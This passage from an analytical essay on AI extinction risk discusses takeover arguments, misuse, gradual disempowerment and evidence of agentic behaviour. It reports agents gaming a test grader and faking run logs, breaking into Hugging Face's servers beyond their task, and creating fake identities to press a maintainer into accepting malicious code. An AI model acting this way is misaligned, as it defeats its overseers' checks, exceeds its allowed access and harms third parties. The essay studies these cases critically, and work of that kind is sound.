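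Whether the AI would lose interest depends on what training has taught it to pursue. A model that pursues a high score only at the moment of grading has nothing left to protect once it has the score. But if a model pursues a score that nobody will ever correct, anyone who could later discover the cheating remains a threat for as long as they have the power to act. The two models might behave identically in training and earn the same scores, so a developer who looked only at those scores could not tell which one he had built. Neither Christiano nor his critics can settle the matter by extrapolating a trend.

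Embezzlers would be safer in a world without auditors, police or courts, but they do not generally try to overthrow the government. This is partly because they would fail, and partly because most of them have a conscience, or at least a family and plans they look forward to. If Christiano is right about capabilities, the prospect of failure would not hold back future AI systems. Whether training would give them anything comparable to a conscience or these attachments is an open question.

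The step from cheating to takeover is therefore the weakest part of his argument. The mechanism he describes could work, and the cheating it starts from has already happened. But BetaKit quotes him as saying that the incidents so far have caused "very small-scale harms", and they can't show whether a stronger system would go on to seek permanent control.

### The people giving the warning

Some sceptics distrust the argument because of who makes it. In an AFP report carried by Gulf News, sceptics pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI both expect to sell shares to the public soon, and that frightening warnings make their products look powerful and worth investing in. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on the committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI, though he gave the lectures in a personal capacity. He also runs a non-profit, the Alignment Research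 Center. Infobae cites the technology site Gizmodo, which remarked that some AI safety organisations raise funds and that urgency helps them do it, but thought it would be cynical to consider only that.

A commercial motive would also fit poorly with what Christiano says. He wants the industry to slow down, which is unlikely to attract investment in it, and he puts his own organisation's chance of success closer to 10 percent than to 50 percent, which is unlikely to help it raise funds. Sceptics have interests as well, and LeCun's company stands to gain if investors decide that language models have reached their limit.

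A shared outlook is a more serious problem than money. Christiano wrote an influential paper on AI safety in 2016 with Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. When Hubinger put the risk of extinction above 10 percent, Hinton told the BBC that 10 percent seemed "a not unreasonable estimate". These people read the same papers and have talked to one another for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their views independently.

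Mowshowitz observes that, apart from the timing, the world Christiano describes is remarkably close to the one he might have described in 2016. Mowshowitz means this as a compliment, and people who expected AI systems to game their objectives before any system was capable of much do deserve credit when it happens. But someone who has expected a pattern for ten years is also more likely to see it in an ambiguous event.

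None of this makes the argument wrong, but it is a reason to check the premises rather than count the people who endorse them. Outsiders can check whether models cheat, because researchers have published detailed accounts of it. It is much harder for them to check how much AI is speeding up research inside the companies, so they mostly have to take insiders' word for it.

### How many people would die

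Even if all five premises are true, human extinction does not necessarily follow. Christiano said it was "reasonably likely many people would die during that transition", or shortly afterwards if people were unable to keep their environment habitable. In September he wrote that "most people could die", but neither phrase refers to everyone.

He also told his audience in Toronto that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. Antena 3 reported this as a warning that many people would most probably die in the near future, which is a stronger claim. The most likely cause of death can still have a probability below half. Cancer, the leading cause in Canada, accounts for about a quarter of deaths. If an AI accident had a one in five chance of killing a typical listener, cancer would account for a quarter of the remaining four fifths, which is also one in five.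 Any higher chance would make AI the most likely cause. His claim is still extraordinary, but it is compatible with most of the audience dying of something else.

The argument for extinction needs a further premise, that the survivors would die too. The AI systems might go on killing people because any remaining humans could threaten them. Or they might alter the planet for their own purposes until nobody could live on it, even if no system set out to kill everyone. Christiano's remark about a habitable environment suggests this second possibility, but he states it as a condition and does not predict it.

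He thinks a takeover would be terrible whether or not it killed people. "Even if we don't die", he said, it would end human sovereignty and self-determination. In his lectures he is therefore arguing that there is a risk of existential catastrophe in the wider sense, probably accompanied by mass death.

### A future danger that needs action now

Russell needs none of Christiano's dates. He does not think that current systems threaten extinction, yet he wants governments to set up a licensing regime now. He did not spell out to AFP how these fit together, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct:

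1. Extinction is irreversible.
2. The remedy is slow. Governments have to pass laws, agree on standards and train inspectors, and they may need other countries to do the same.
3. Nobody knows when a dangerous system will arrive, so nobody can be sure that it will arrive after the remedy is ready.

The town with the cracked dam knew when the snow would melt, so it could work out the last safe day to vote. Without a known date, governments can't work out a last safe day to act, and the risk grows with each year they wait. Suppose a licensing regime takes four years to build, and a dangerous system will arrive at some point in the next 20 years, with every year equally likely. If governments start today, the chance that the system arrives before the regime is ready is 20 percent. If they start three years from now, it is 35 percent. Waiting three years therefore adds 15 percentage points to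 the risk, even if no danger exists today.

A sceptic might put the chance that such a system arrives at all in those 20 years at only one in ten. Three years of waiting would then add 1.5 percentage points to the risk, which is much less but still a lot if everyone could die. If the sceptic is instead certain that nothing dangerous can arrive for ten years, governments can wait six years at no extra risk. The case for waiting therefore depends less on whether the danger is distant on average than on whether anyone can rule out the early years. LeCun's doubts about language models would have to be close to certainties to rule out those years.

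This reasoning is too broad, because it would justify preparing for almost anything. A hostile alien landing would also be irreversible, defences would take years to build, and nobody knows when it might happen. Kaplan, who ranks extinction by AI with aliens landing tomorrow, could fairly say that these three premises don't make either danger worth a government's time. The argument also needs a reason to think the danger is real. Russell has one that does not apply to aliens, since several of the world's richest companies are trying to build superintelligence. In 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and industry figures, including the heads of the leading American laboratories, signed a statement calling on the world to take extinction risk from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war, which governments prepare for without knowing when the next one will come.

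Knowing what to prepare is harder. Regulators who license aircraft and medicines know a good deal about how things go wrong. Aviation inspectors, for example, learned what to look for from a long series of crashes. Nobody has seen the machine that Russell fears, and he stresses how little people may be able to foresee. He told AFP that chimpanzees asked how humans could wipe them out "probably wouldn't be able to give you all the right answers". If people are similarly limited, a regulator who listed forbidden abilities today might well leave out the one that mattered.

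This weakens the case for any particular rule more than the case for starting to regulate. Inspectors could begin with faults developers have already found, such as models that cheat on their tests or break out of a closed environment, and a government that already had inspectors could respond sooner to unforeseen faults. Russell fears that it may take "a massive, Chernobyl-scale disaster" to make governments act. People survived Chernobyl and wrote better rules for reactors, but a disaster caused by a superintelligent machine might leave no one to do the same. In the meantime, he worries about terrorists using AI, and a licensing regime could hinder them even if no machine ever pursued a goal of its own.

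## The view that catastrophe does not require AI agency

Sceptics and alarmed insiders mostly argue about AI that pursues a goal and works around anyone who tries to stop it. Other researchers think this leaves out much of the danger. They describe three ways AI could ruin humanity's future even if no AI system tried to. People could deliberately use a capable AI tool to do terrible harm. Many smaller harms could weaken societies until they cannot absorb a shock. Or people could hand so much work and so many decisions to machines that they can no longer take them back.

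### People supply the goals

The dangerous AI system Carlsmith describes has advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. When a person misuses AI, the system needs only the advanced capability, because the person can do the planning and already understands what power makes possible.

Suppose an intelligence agency wants a lasting hold over a rival government. It has a model that finds software flaws better than any human but does nothing until someone asks. An officer gives the model the code that runs the rival's telephone network, and it returns a list of flaws. The officers pick one that nobody is likely to notice and ask for a program to exploit it. When the rival's engineers become suspicious, the officers suspend the operation for six months. The officers choose every step themselves, and eventually they can read every minister's messages and blackmail whomever they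 like.

Carlsmith doubted that a system that does not seek power could cause a catastrophe, because it would not resist when people tried to contain it. That reason does not apply here, because the officers would resist. The officers and the model together have all three of his properties, so this scenario still involves agency, but the agency comes from the users rather than the machine. Evidence about whether today's models have goals is therefore irrelevant to this danger.

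A machine's agency still affects how much harm its users can do. One person can direct only a few systems at once, and people who conspire leave messages, purchases and witnesses for the police to find. A tool that plans for itself loosens these limits and also helps people who plan badly. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which expected the apocalypse, recruited trained scientists but still failed to make an effective biological weapon in the 1990s. Researchers have begun to measure in laboratories how much AI systems would help with such work, an effect known as uplift.

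Misuse could more easily end in tyranny than in extinction, though a permanent tyranny would still be an existential catastrophe. Far more people want to rule others than want to end humanity. The officers in the example want a government to obey them, and extinction would kill them too.

A group like Aum might want everyone dead, but it would also need a way to kill them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people live far apart and that some depend much less than others on modern infrastructure. A process that destroyed the world's institutions would therefore need another way to kill the survivors. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* classes misuse among "crisis risks", which can kill people but not end civilisation. That fits the cases it mentions, such as Anthropic's disclosure that Iran had used its AI to attack American ships,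 but those cases do not show that misuse of a much more capable tool would also stop short of ending civilisation.

### Many small failures, then a shock

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is a single abrupt event, such as a superintelligence seizing power. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions weaken economies, governments and public trust for years, until a trigger causes a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

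Her main example is set in 2040, when faked videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash and people riot. Governments cannot coordinate a response because few people trust what they are told and each government has its own crisis. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

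Such damage could build up unnoticed. Suppose a country gets through a long blackout if other countries send spare equipment, the government can pay for emergency supplies, or people follow official instructions. If each of these safeguards fails independently 10 percent of the time, all three fail together once in a thousand blackouts. If years of disruptions, none of which looks like a catastrophe when it happens, raise each failure rate to 50 percent, all three fail together once in eight blackouts, even though the blackouts are no worse than before.

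Most of the steps in the scenario need little functional agency. Programs that fake videos or recognise faces do not have to plan. The hacked household devices do have some ability to act as agents, and somebody has to organise the attack on the grids. Kasirzadeh leaves open who does so, and either a hostile state or a machine could do it.

The hardest part of her argument is showing that the collapse would be irreversible. To the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out, she replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed. That is a good reason to think a collapse could spread everywhere, but not that it would be permanent. The pandemic is an awkward example because the world economy shrank in 2020 but was larger than before the pandemic by the end of 2021. Grey and Segerie report earlier research that found an irrecoverable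 collapse possible but extremely improbable.

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects more generally in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that Kasirzadeh includes only feedback that makes things worse. Real societies also have feedback that slows a crisis down. On 6 May 2010, for example, automated selling helped push American share indices down by more than 5 percent in a few minutes. An exchange in Chicago then paused trading in one important contract for five seconds, prices began to recover, and regulators later added more such safeguards. Kasirzadeh's scenario would be more convincing if it explained why every safeguard of this kind fails.

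### Handing over the work

The third route to catastrophe requires neither a malicious actor nor a sudden shock. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because of voting and consumer choice, and partly, though less visibly, because they cannot run without people. Companies need workers, who spend their wages on what other companies make. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Governments that depend on oil revenue can ignore their citizens more easily than those that depend on taxes, and a government funded by the profits of AI companies might be similar.

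An invented country shows how people could lose control without anyone taking it from them:

1. An accounting firm lets AI systems run its audits and halves its prices. Its rivals must copy it or lose their clients.
2. Students see no future in accountancy and stop training for it. Fifteen years later, hardly anyone can check a company's books without a machine.
3. Other trades go the same way. Wages dry up, and the government lives mainly on taxes from AI companies, out of which it pays every citizen an allowance.
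4. The army and the police automate because neighbouring countries have done so. A general strike no longer hurts anyone much, and there are few soldiers left to refuse an order.
5. Voters elect a party that promises to put people back in charge. Its ministers discover that nobody else knows how to run the courts or the power stations, and that switching off the machines would leave the country poor and defenceless.

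Every machine in this story does what its owner asks, which is why Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough. The obvious remedies can also backfire. The allowance, for example, keeps people out of poverty but makes them dependent on a government that no longer needs them.

Kulveit and colleagues write that gradual disempowerment can happen without any "deliberate or even agentic action by AIs". This is true if agency means having goals of one's own or scheming for power. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise describes gradual loss of control as unintentional and "multi-agent", with no single agent behind it. But a system that runs an audit or a power station still has to choose and adjust its actions over many steps. Gradual disempowerment therefore requires more of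 this functional agency than misuse or accumulation does, and across almost the whole economy. If LeCun is right about the limits of language models, they will never be able to take over that much work. His doubts are much less reassuring about misuse, which requires only a tool that is very good at something dangerous.

In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people would stay rich but have less and less influence over what happens. In the worse case, absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and suppliers would stop producing what people need because other customers pay more. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that this "could plausibly lead to human extinction". They also quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50 percent chance that humanity would gradually cede the Earth to AI and then die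 out from pollution, resource depletion or war. That is his personal estimate, and few people give one so high.

One objection is that people would still own the machines and could live on the income. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument that ownership gives little protection when technology changes quickly, as when the English landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. But the aristocrats did not starve, so their loss of relative power is a poor example of how people could go extinct. Disempowerment would lead to extinction only if something overrode both the property rights of billions of people and their ability to defend themselves.

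People might also resist. Jedlička criticises Kulveit and colleagues, as he does Kasirzadeh, for describing a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. A backlash against data centres is already growing in the United States, according to GZERO Media. Kulveit and colleagues answer that any country that holds back may fall behind those that don't, so resistance would need international coordination. Jedlička thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI could set off abrupt social conflict before the technology arrives, and he does not claim that resistance would make everyone safe. If he is right, a smooth slide into disaster is less likely, but the conflict might be violent.

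### When a loss becomes permanent

All three routes have to get from serious harm to permanent harm, and Sienicki and Sienicki insist that this step needs its own argument. They separate the chance of a catastrophe from the chance that humanity comes through it. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, and let Q be the chance that, once C has happened, people avoid extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. Then:

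P(existential catastrophe) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(existential catastrophe without C)

The last term covers losses that involve no sudden disaster, such as gradual disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki give no numbers. If, for illustration, C has a 20 percent chance, Q is 95 percent and the last term is 2 percent, the first term is 20 percent × 5 percent = 1 percent and the total is 3 percent. Better preparations for recovery, such as food stores and spare grid equipment, might raise Q to 99 percent. That would cut the first term from 1 percent to 0.2 percent without making the catastrophe less likely. It would not reduce the last term, because food stores do not help people regain a say in how their country is run.

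A collapse is irreversible only if the survivors can never regain the knowledge, organisation and means to rebuild, even if it is terrible or lasts for centuries. Similarly, delegation becomes permanent disempowerment only when people have no realistic way left to replace the machines or change their objectives. By this test, the invented country's loss is not yet permanent at step 5, because it could spend a generation retraining engineers and accountants, at enormous cost. The loss would become permanent if something always prevented that retraining, such as an automated army controlled by someone else.

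### Blaming the machine

Some critics also emphasise the role of human users, but they do so to argue against talk of extinction. The L.A. Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) argues that the systems involved in the recent hacks were still under human control, and that the humans had encouraged the behaviour and stopped paying attention. OpenAI had switched off safeguards before its agents attacked Hugging Face. The column quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who blames "the humans who failed at engineering safe testing conditions". On this view, stories about rogue machines let companies and armies escape responsibility. The column's gravest example is an American air strike on a primary school at the start of the Iran war, which killed as many as 180 people after the military had relied on AI to identify the target.

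The columnist is right about who should answer for these events, but assigning blame doesn't remove the danger. If an engineer leaves a floodgate open and goes home, the flood is his fault, but it still drowns people. A system that nobody is watching isn't under control in any useful sense either. The columnist also takes comfort from RAND researchers' finding that the three extinction threats they studied would all require human action. But misuse is human action, and gradual disempowerment consists of a series of human decisions, so the need for human involvement doesn't rule out either of them.

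Two writers in the Breakthrough Journal, who describe themselves as long-standing supporters of technological progress, come closer to this view. They doubt that AI systems act on motives of their own, but say that software "need not be autonomous, much less self aware, to do terrible damage". They want the debate to focus on plausible catastrophes, such as a nuclear war that AI helped to start, which would be unthinkable even if it left survivors. They also call the idea of misalignment incoherent, because people apply the word both to a model that obeys an order to make a bioweapon and to a model that disobeys its instructions. This is a fair criticism of the International AI Safety Report's broad definition, but not of the narrower one.

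The two writers think talk of existential risk has drawn attention away from misuse. Kasirzadeh thinks the two subjects belong together, because the harms people already complain about could add up to an existential catastrophe. She proposes that regulators in different sectors share what they see, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system, and that there also be central oversight of the most advanced AI. Someone who accepted only the Breakthrough Journal's argument would still have good reason to support this sharing among regulators.

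Even if the sceptics are right that no existing AI system has goals of its own, a catastrophe could still be close. A malicious user does not need an AI system with goals, and faked videos and automated surveillance are already in use. Misuse and accumulation require the least from AI systems, but they are more likely to lead to mass death, tyranny or collapse than to extinction. Gradual disempowerment could in principle continue until nobody was left, but only once machines could do nearly all the work that keeps people alive.

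## Do today's systems act as agents?

In 2021 Carlsmith judged that existing AI lacked agentic planning, strategic awareness or both. Since then developers have connected models to tools and left them to work for days at a time, so people can now check by looking at what the systems do. Functional agency has several parts that leave traces in a system's logs:

- the length of the tasks it can complete
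- persistence when something blocks it
- sub-goals that nobody requested
- coordination with other agents
- goals that last after the task has ended

A system could complete long tasks, get around obstacles and recruit other agents, yet drop its goal as soon as the task ended. Such a system would have little reason to hold on to power.

Researchers often write that an agent "believed" or "wanted" something. This is shorthand for what the agent wrote in its chain of thought and what it did next. It leaves open whether the agent experienced anything.

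### Length of task

The usual measure is the 50% time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. The method, from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has three steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take when they succeed. The full set has more than a hundred tasks, and METR estimates the times for those without reliable human results.
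2. The model attempts each task six times. A program marks the results, and reviewers look for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs.

The curve has this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. The horizon therefore measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works. When agents complete a task, they typically finish several times faster than people.

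GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about three and a half minutes when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks. GPT-5, released in August 2025, reached 214 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary source that draws on METR's data file, gives 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, 5.9 hours for GPT-5.2 in December and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR then put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours". The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, and about every 131 days from 2023 onward.

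METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. This may be because the estimate depends on the task lengths at which a model starts to fail, and a model that completes nearly every task provides few failures. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 already runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. Mythos Preview's result of "at least 16 hours" therefore means that it reached the limit of what these tasks can reliably measure, and nobody knows how far above 16 hours its actual figure is.

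Horizons are much shorter at an 80% success rate than at 50%. Metavert puts Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at about 70 minutes and its 50% horizon at 12 hours. Those figures imply a β of about 0.6, and on that curve the model has roughly a 66% chance of completing a task that takes a person four hours. OpenAI has seen a similar gap in its own work. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully still needed human intervention.

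METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs because they are self-contained, have clear criteria for success, and require no knowledge of a particular workplace. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program marks it.

These limits are reassuring about plans that fail if any one step fails. If such a plan has ten steps and each has an 80 percent chance of success, the whole plan works about one time in nine. The limits are less reassuring when an agent can retry a failed step or pass it to hundreds of other agents, because only one attempt at each step has to succeed.

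### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had hundreds of other agents to rely on. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account of what the agents did and why, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

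The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, the agent must use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string, the "flag". OpenAI ran the test in a closed environment and disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are unintentionally impossible to solve as instructed.

On 7 July, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents that it had meant to isolate from one another. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible found a way to leave a message asking other agents for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting replies and new questions. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

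The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks. They could have submitted the flags at once and received perfect scores. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they inferred from it that a grader would read the record of each run and fail any agent that had obtained the flag improperly. They spent days trying to fool this grader, but OpenAI had not installed one.

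This led them to Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records of earlier test runs that would show how the grader worked. On 11 July a few agents got into the company's systems, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to help. About 700 took part. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, for reasons the investigators could not establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

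Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer. Early accounts, such as Fortune's in July (2026), had said they were looking for the answers to the test. An AI model classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and found interest in the scorer in 97 and interest in solutions or records of other runs in 89. It judged understanding the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 of them, and finding solutions or records for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and note that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

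The transcripts contradict Fortune's claim that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and Wijk and colleagues found none that concluded it was an intended part of the test. One agent reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That may well be true, and an agent can know it is hacking without wanting to damage anything.

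All these numbers are approximate. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. A small share of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. In its reading, Sol made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

### Persistence past obstacles

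Similar behaviour had appeared on routine work, so the fact that ExploitGym requires hacking is probably not the whole explanation. On 8 May, OpenAI gave an agent in training a spreadsheet to complete from files that it could not reach. After working on the problem for a long time, the agent tried and failed to get onto the internet through an internal service. Four days later, another agent was missing a file on proteins and left a note for any other agent that might have a copy.

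Agents also resumed the practice after losing their first message board. In late June they took administrator control of the service where they left their notes, and on 4 July their traffic crashed it. OpenAI replaced the service because of the security breach. This wiped the messages, though the people leading the response did not yet know about the message board. Two days after the replacement, agents had set up a new one. They had no memory of the old board, but OpenAI had trained their model during the weeks when earlier agents were using such boards.

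OpenAI had also trained this research model to be highly persistent and to collaborate with other agents. It accounted for about 95 percent of the agents in the attack. A developer who wants an agent to finish long tasks has to reward it for continuing after a setback, and it is hard to do that without also rewarding it for continuing when it should stop.

Scruples sometimes held the agents back, but Wijk and colleagues found that they only rarely limited what the agents did. One agent judged the attack malicious and left it alone. Another belonged to a group that was cheating on a test and using computers without permission. It asked the group whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. A third agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the agent that had asked obeyed.

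### Sub-goals that nobody requested

Agents with the innocuous goal of retrieving a flag ended up attacking Hugging Face, a company that had nothing to do with their task. They had to satisfy a grader to get credit for the flag, which required knowing how the grader worked, so they looked for old records at Hugging Face to find out. Each sub-goal makes sense as a means to the one before it.

Some sub-goals were less specific. Of the 100 agents in the sample, 66 showed a broader interest in credentials or shared infrastructure, and 44 were exploring to see what they could find. Instrumental convergence predicts this kind of interest. However, the agents wanted this access for the test, and in the published reasoning none of them mentions any other use for it.

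At least a fifth of the agents also showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own runs, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained faked entries. The faked entries that the investigators found were small, obvious trial attempts. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' stated purpose was to fool the automatic scorer, and reasoning about how to hide from people was rare and weak.

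The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw something similar later that month. Its *Incident Report* disclosed that agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations during a routine test of hacking ability. AISI ran the test 122 times with several models and counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, spread across 10 of the runs, as Cyber Daily reported. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical paper as saying that the attempts failed and that, as far as AISI knows, nobody was harmed.

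*AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) describes the most striking case, in which agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to press the project's maintainer into approving it. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the AI Security Institute said that the agents showed "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours" and that the incident was more severe than it had anticipated. At Hugging Face, the agents had mostly tried to deceive a program. Here the target was a person, although he could only block one piece of code and could not switch the agents off.

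AISI then tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, in a full simulation and without OpenAI's filters against hacking. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the model completed a software supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others will install) in 29.2 percent of runs. Nobody had asked for the attack, and the targets were outside the model's task. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3 percent of runs.

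The figures count completed attacks, so they combine a model's readiness to start an attack with its ability to finish one. They don't prove that Astra is almost five times as inclined to misbehave, because a better hacker would complete more attacks even if both models started them equally often. The distinction hardly matters to the victims, but it does matter for predicting what the next model will do. If skill improves while the inclination stays constant, completed attacks will level off at the rate at which models attempt them. If the inclination grows too, completed attacks could keep rising until they occur in every run.

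### Coordination with other agents

The messages at OpenAI show a division of labour. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of those on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. The group developed words for claiming, pausing and vetoing a job. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, several began to sign their messages cryptographically so that others could verify who had written them.

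Some agents gave up their own chances for the group. An experiment that could reveal how the scorer worked might also ruin the run of the agent that tried it, so coordinators looked for volunteers with little time left. One agent still had a very large budget of computing time, but its peers urged it to run the experiment. It concluded "Sacrifice rational", reasoning that its own prospects were probably near zero already.

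The coordination was also clumsy. One agent proposed a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Others confidently predicted when their computers would reset and were wrong. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, but the group never found a general way to fool the scorer in the period they studied. The researchers could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

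Nearly all these agents were copies of one model, and many had the same problem, so they had little to negotiate about. Human conspirators, by contrast, have to find one another, agree on an aim and worry about informers. The investigators found no case of an agent trying to alert a human, and only three to six of an agent considering it. One agent found exposed credentials, considered reporting them and decided that this was not its task. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 percent joined the attack.

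OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so fewer than one in ten used the board. Those that found it usually had impossible tasks and were already looking for a way to cheat. The evidence shows that agents in that position are very likely to join in, but not how an agent with a solvable task would respond to the same invitation.

### Goals that outlast a task

The first agent to post on the main board was running out of budget when a new agent with the same task and far more time introduced itself. The first agent wrote up its findings for the new one, which took charge of the research. In a separate test on 19 July, according to OpenAI, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

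In both cases the work continued after the agent that began it was gone, but it is less clear whether a goal persisted too. The new agent had the same task as its predecessor, so it would have pursued the same flag even without any notes. Nothing in the published transcripts suggests that either agent would have had anything left to do if the test had been removed.

Training can preserve tendencies, which are more general than notes. Researchers at OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to improvise message boards since at least May. The Decoder reported that METR has documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies. A model can tend to cheat for whatever score is on offer in every task it does without pursuing a single aim from one task to the next, just as a man who cheats at every game may have no plan beyond the current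 one.

Several agents agreed to experiments that would probably end their own runs, which also counts against a lasting wish to survive. This makes it unlikely that they resisted failure because each was protecting its own existence. It doesn't necessarily make a swarm of them easier to stop, because a group whose members accept being lost can be harder to deter than one whose members try to survive.

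### "Of their own volition"

The two writers in the Breakthrough Journal see "little evidence" in the Hugging Face case that agents act of their own volition. They think the agents used tactics learned in training, where undetected cheating earned a reward. OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks, enormous computing budgets and a poorly secured environment, and switched off its usual safeguards. Melanie Mitchell, quoted in the L.A. Times, also blames the people who failed to make the tests safe. The Breakthrough writers add that every high-profile incident has involved models under test, and that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial products with reasonable safeguards.

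OpenAI and AISI were both careless. OpenAI missed several warning signs in the weeks before the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board, but they decided not to stop the test. AISI had given its agents internet access without explicitly telling them what they must not do there, according to Out-Law.

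A careless set-up explains why the agents were able to get out, but not why they tried. ExploitGym's instructions clearly limited agents to the specified flaw, and the agents discussed this rule at length while looking for ways around it. AISI's agents had less guidance, but people generally know without a written rule not to invent false identities to push malicious code on a stranger.

The learned tactics are a better explanation and fit the facts well. Christiano also starts from them, and compares the attack to an attempted takeover without the ambition. He and the Breakthrough Journal therefore largely agree about why the agents cheated, but disagree about whether more capable models will use the same tactics on the people who supervise them.

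If "volition" means having goals that nobody supplied, the writers are right that the incident provides little evidence of it, since the agents were trying to get a passing score on a test that OpenAI had set. But an agent does not need that kind of volition to choose a victim nobody had mentioned, recruit helpers and keep going for days. One of the investigators, giving a personal view on Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot". That is a judgement about future systems, which the events of July alone cannot confirm.

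Researchers could help separate the explanations by repeating the tests with tasks that can be completed honestly, explicit prohibitions and the safeguards that commercial products have. If unsanctioned action almost disappeared, the set-up would be the main explanation. If it continued at a similar rate, clearer rules and standard safeguards would not be enough to prevent it.

The other experiment would remove the reason for cheating. Researchers could give a group of agents confirmed passing scores, tell them that a person will review their conduct later, and leave them with spare time and access. Agents that had merely learned tactics for passing tests should stop there. Agents on the path that Christiano fears would use the time to keep their access or interfere with the review. The whole group would need to have passed, because some agents in July kept helping others after they had given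 up on passing themselves. Even then, good behaviour would be weaker evidence than bad behaviour, because a capable model might recognise the test.

Wijk and colleagues could do neither. OpenAI had locked away the research model after the incident, and the agreed scope of the investigation excluded whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances and how training had produced their behaviour.

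The table sorts the evidence on each part of agency.

| Part of agency | Shown | Disputed | Not seen in these cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of task | An even chance on software tasks that take a person about 12 hours | How far the best models exceed 16 hours, and how much carries over to messier work | 80 percent success on tasks that take a person a full day |
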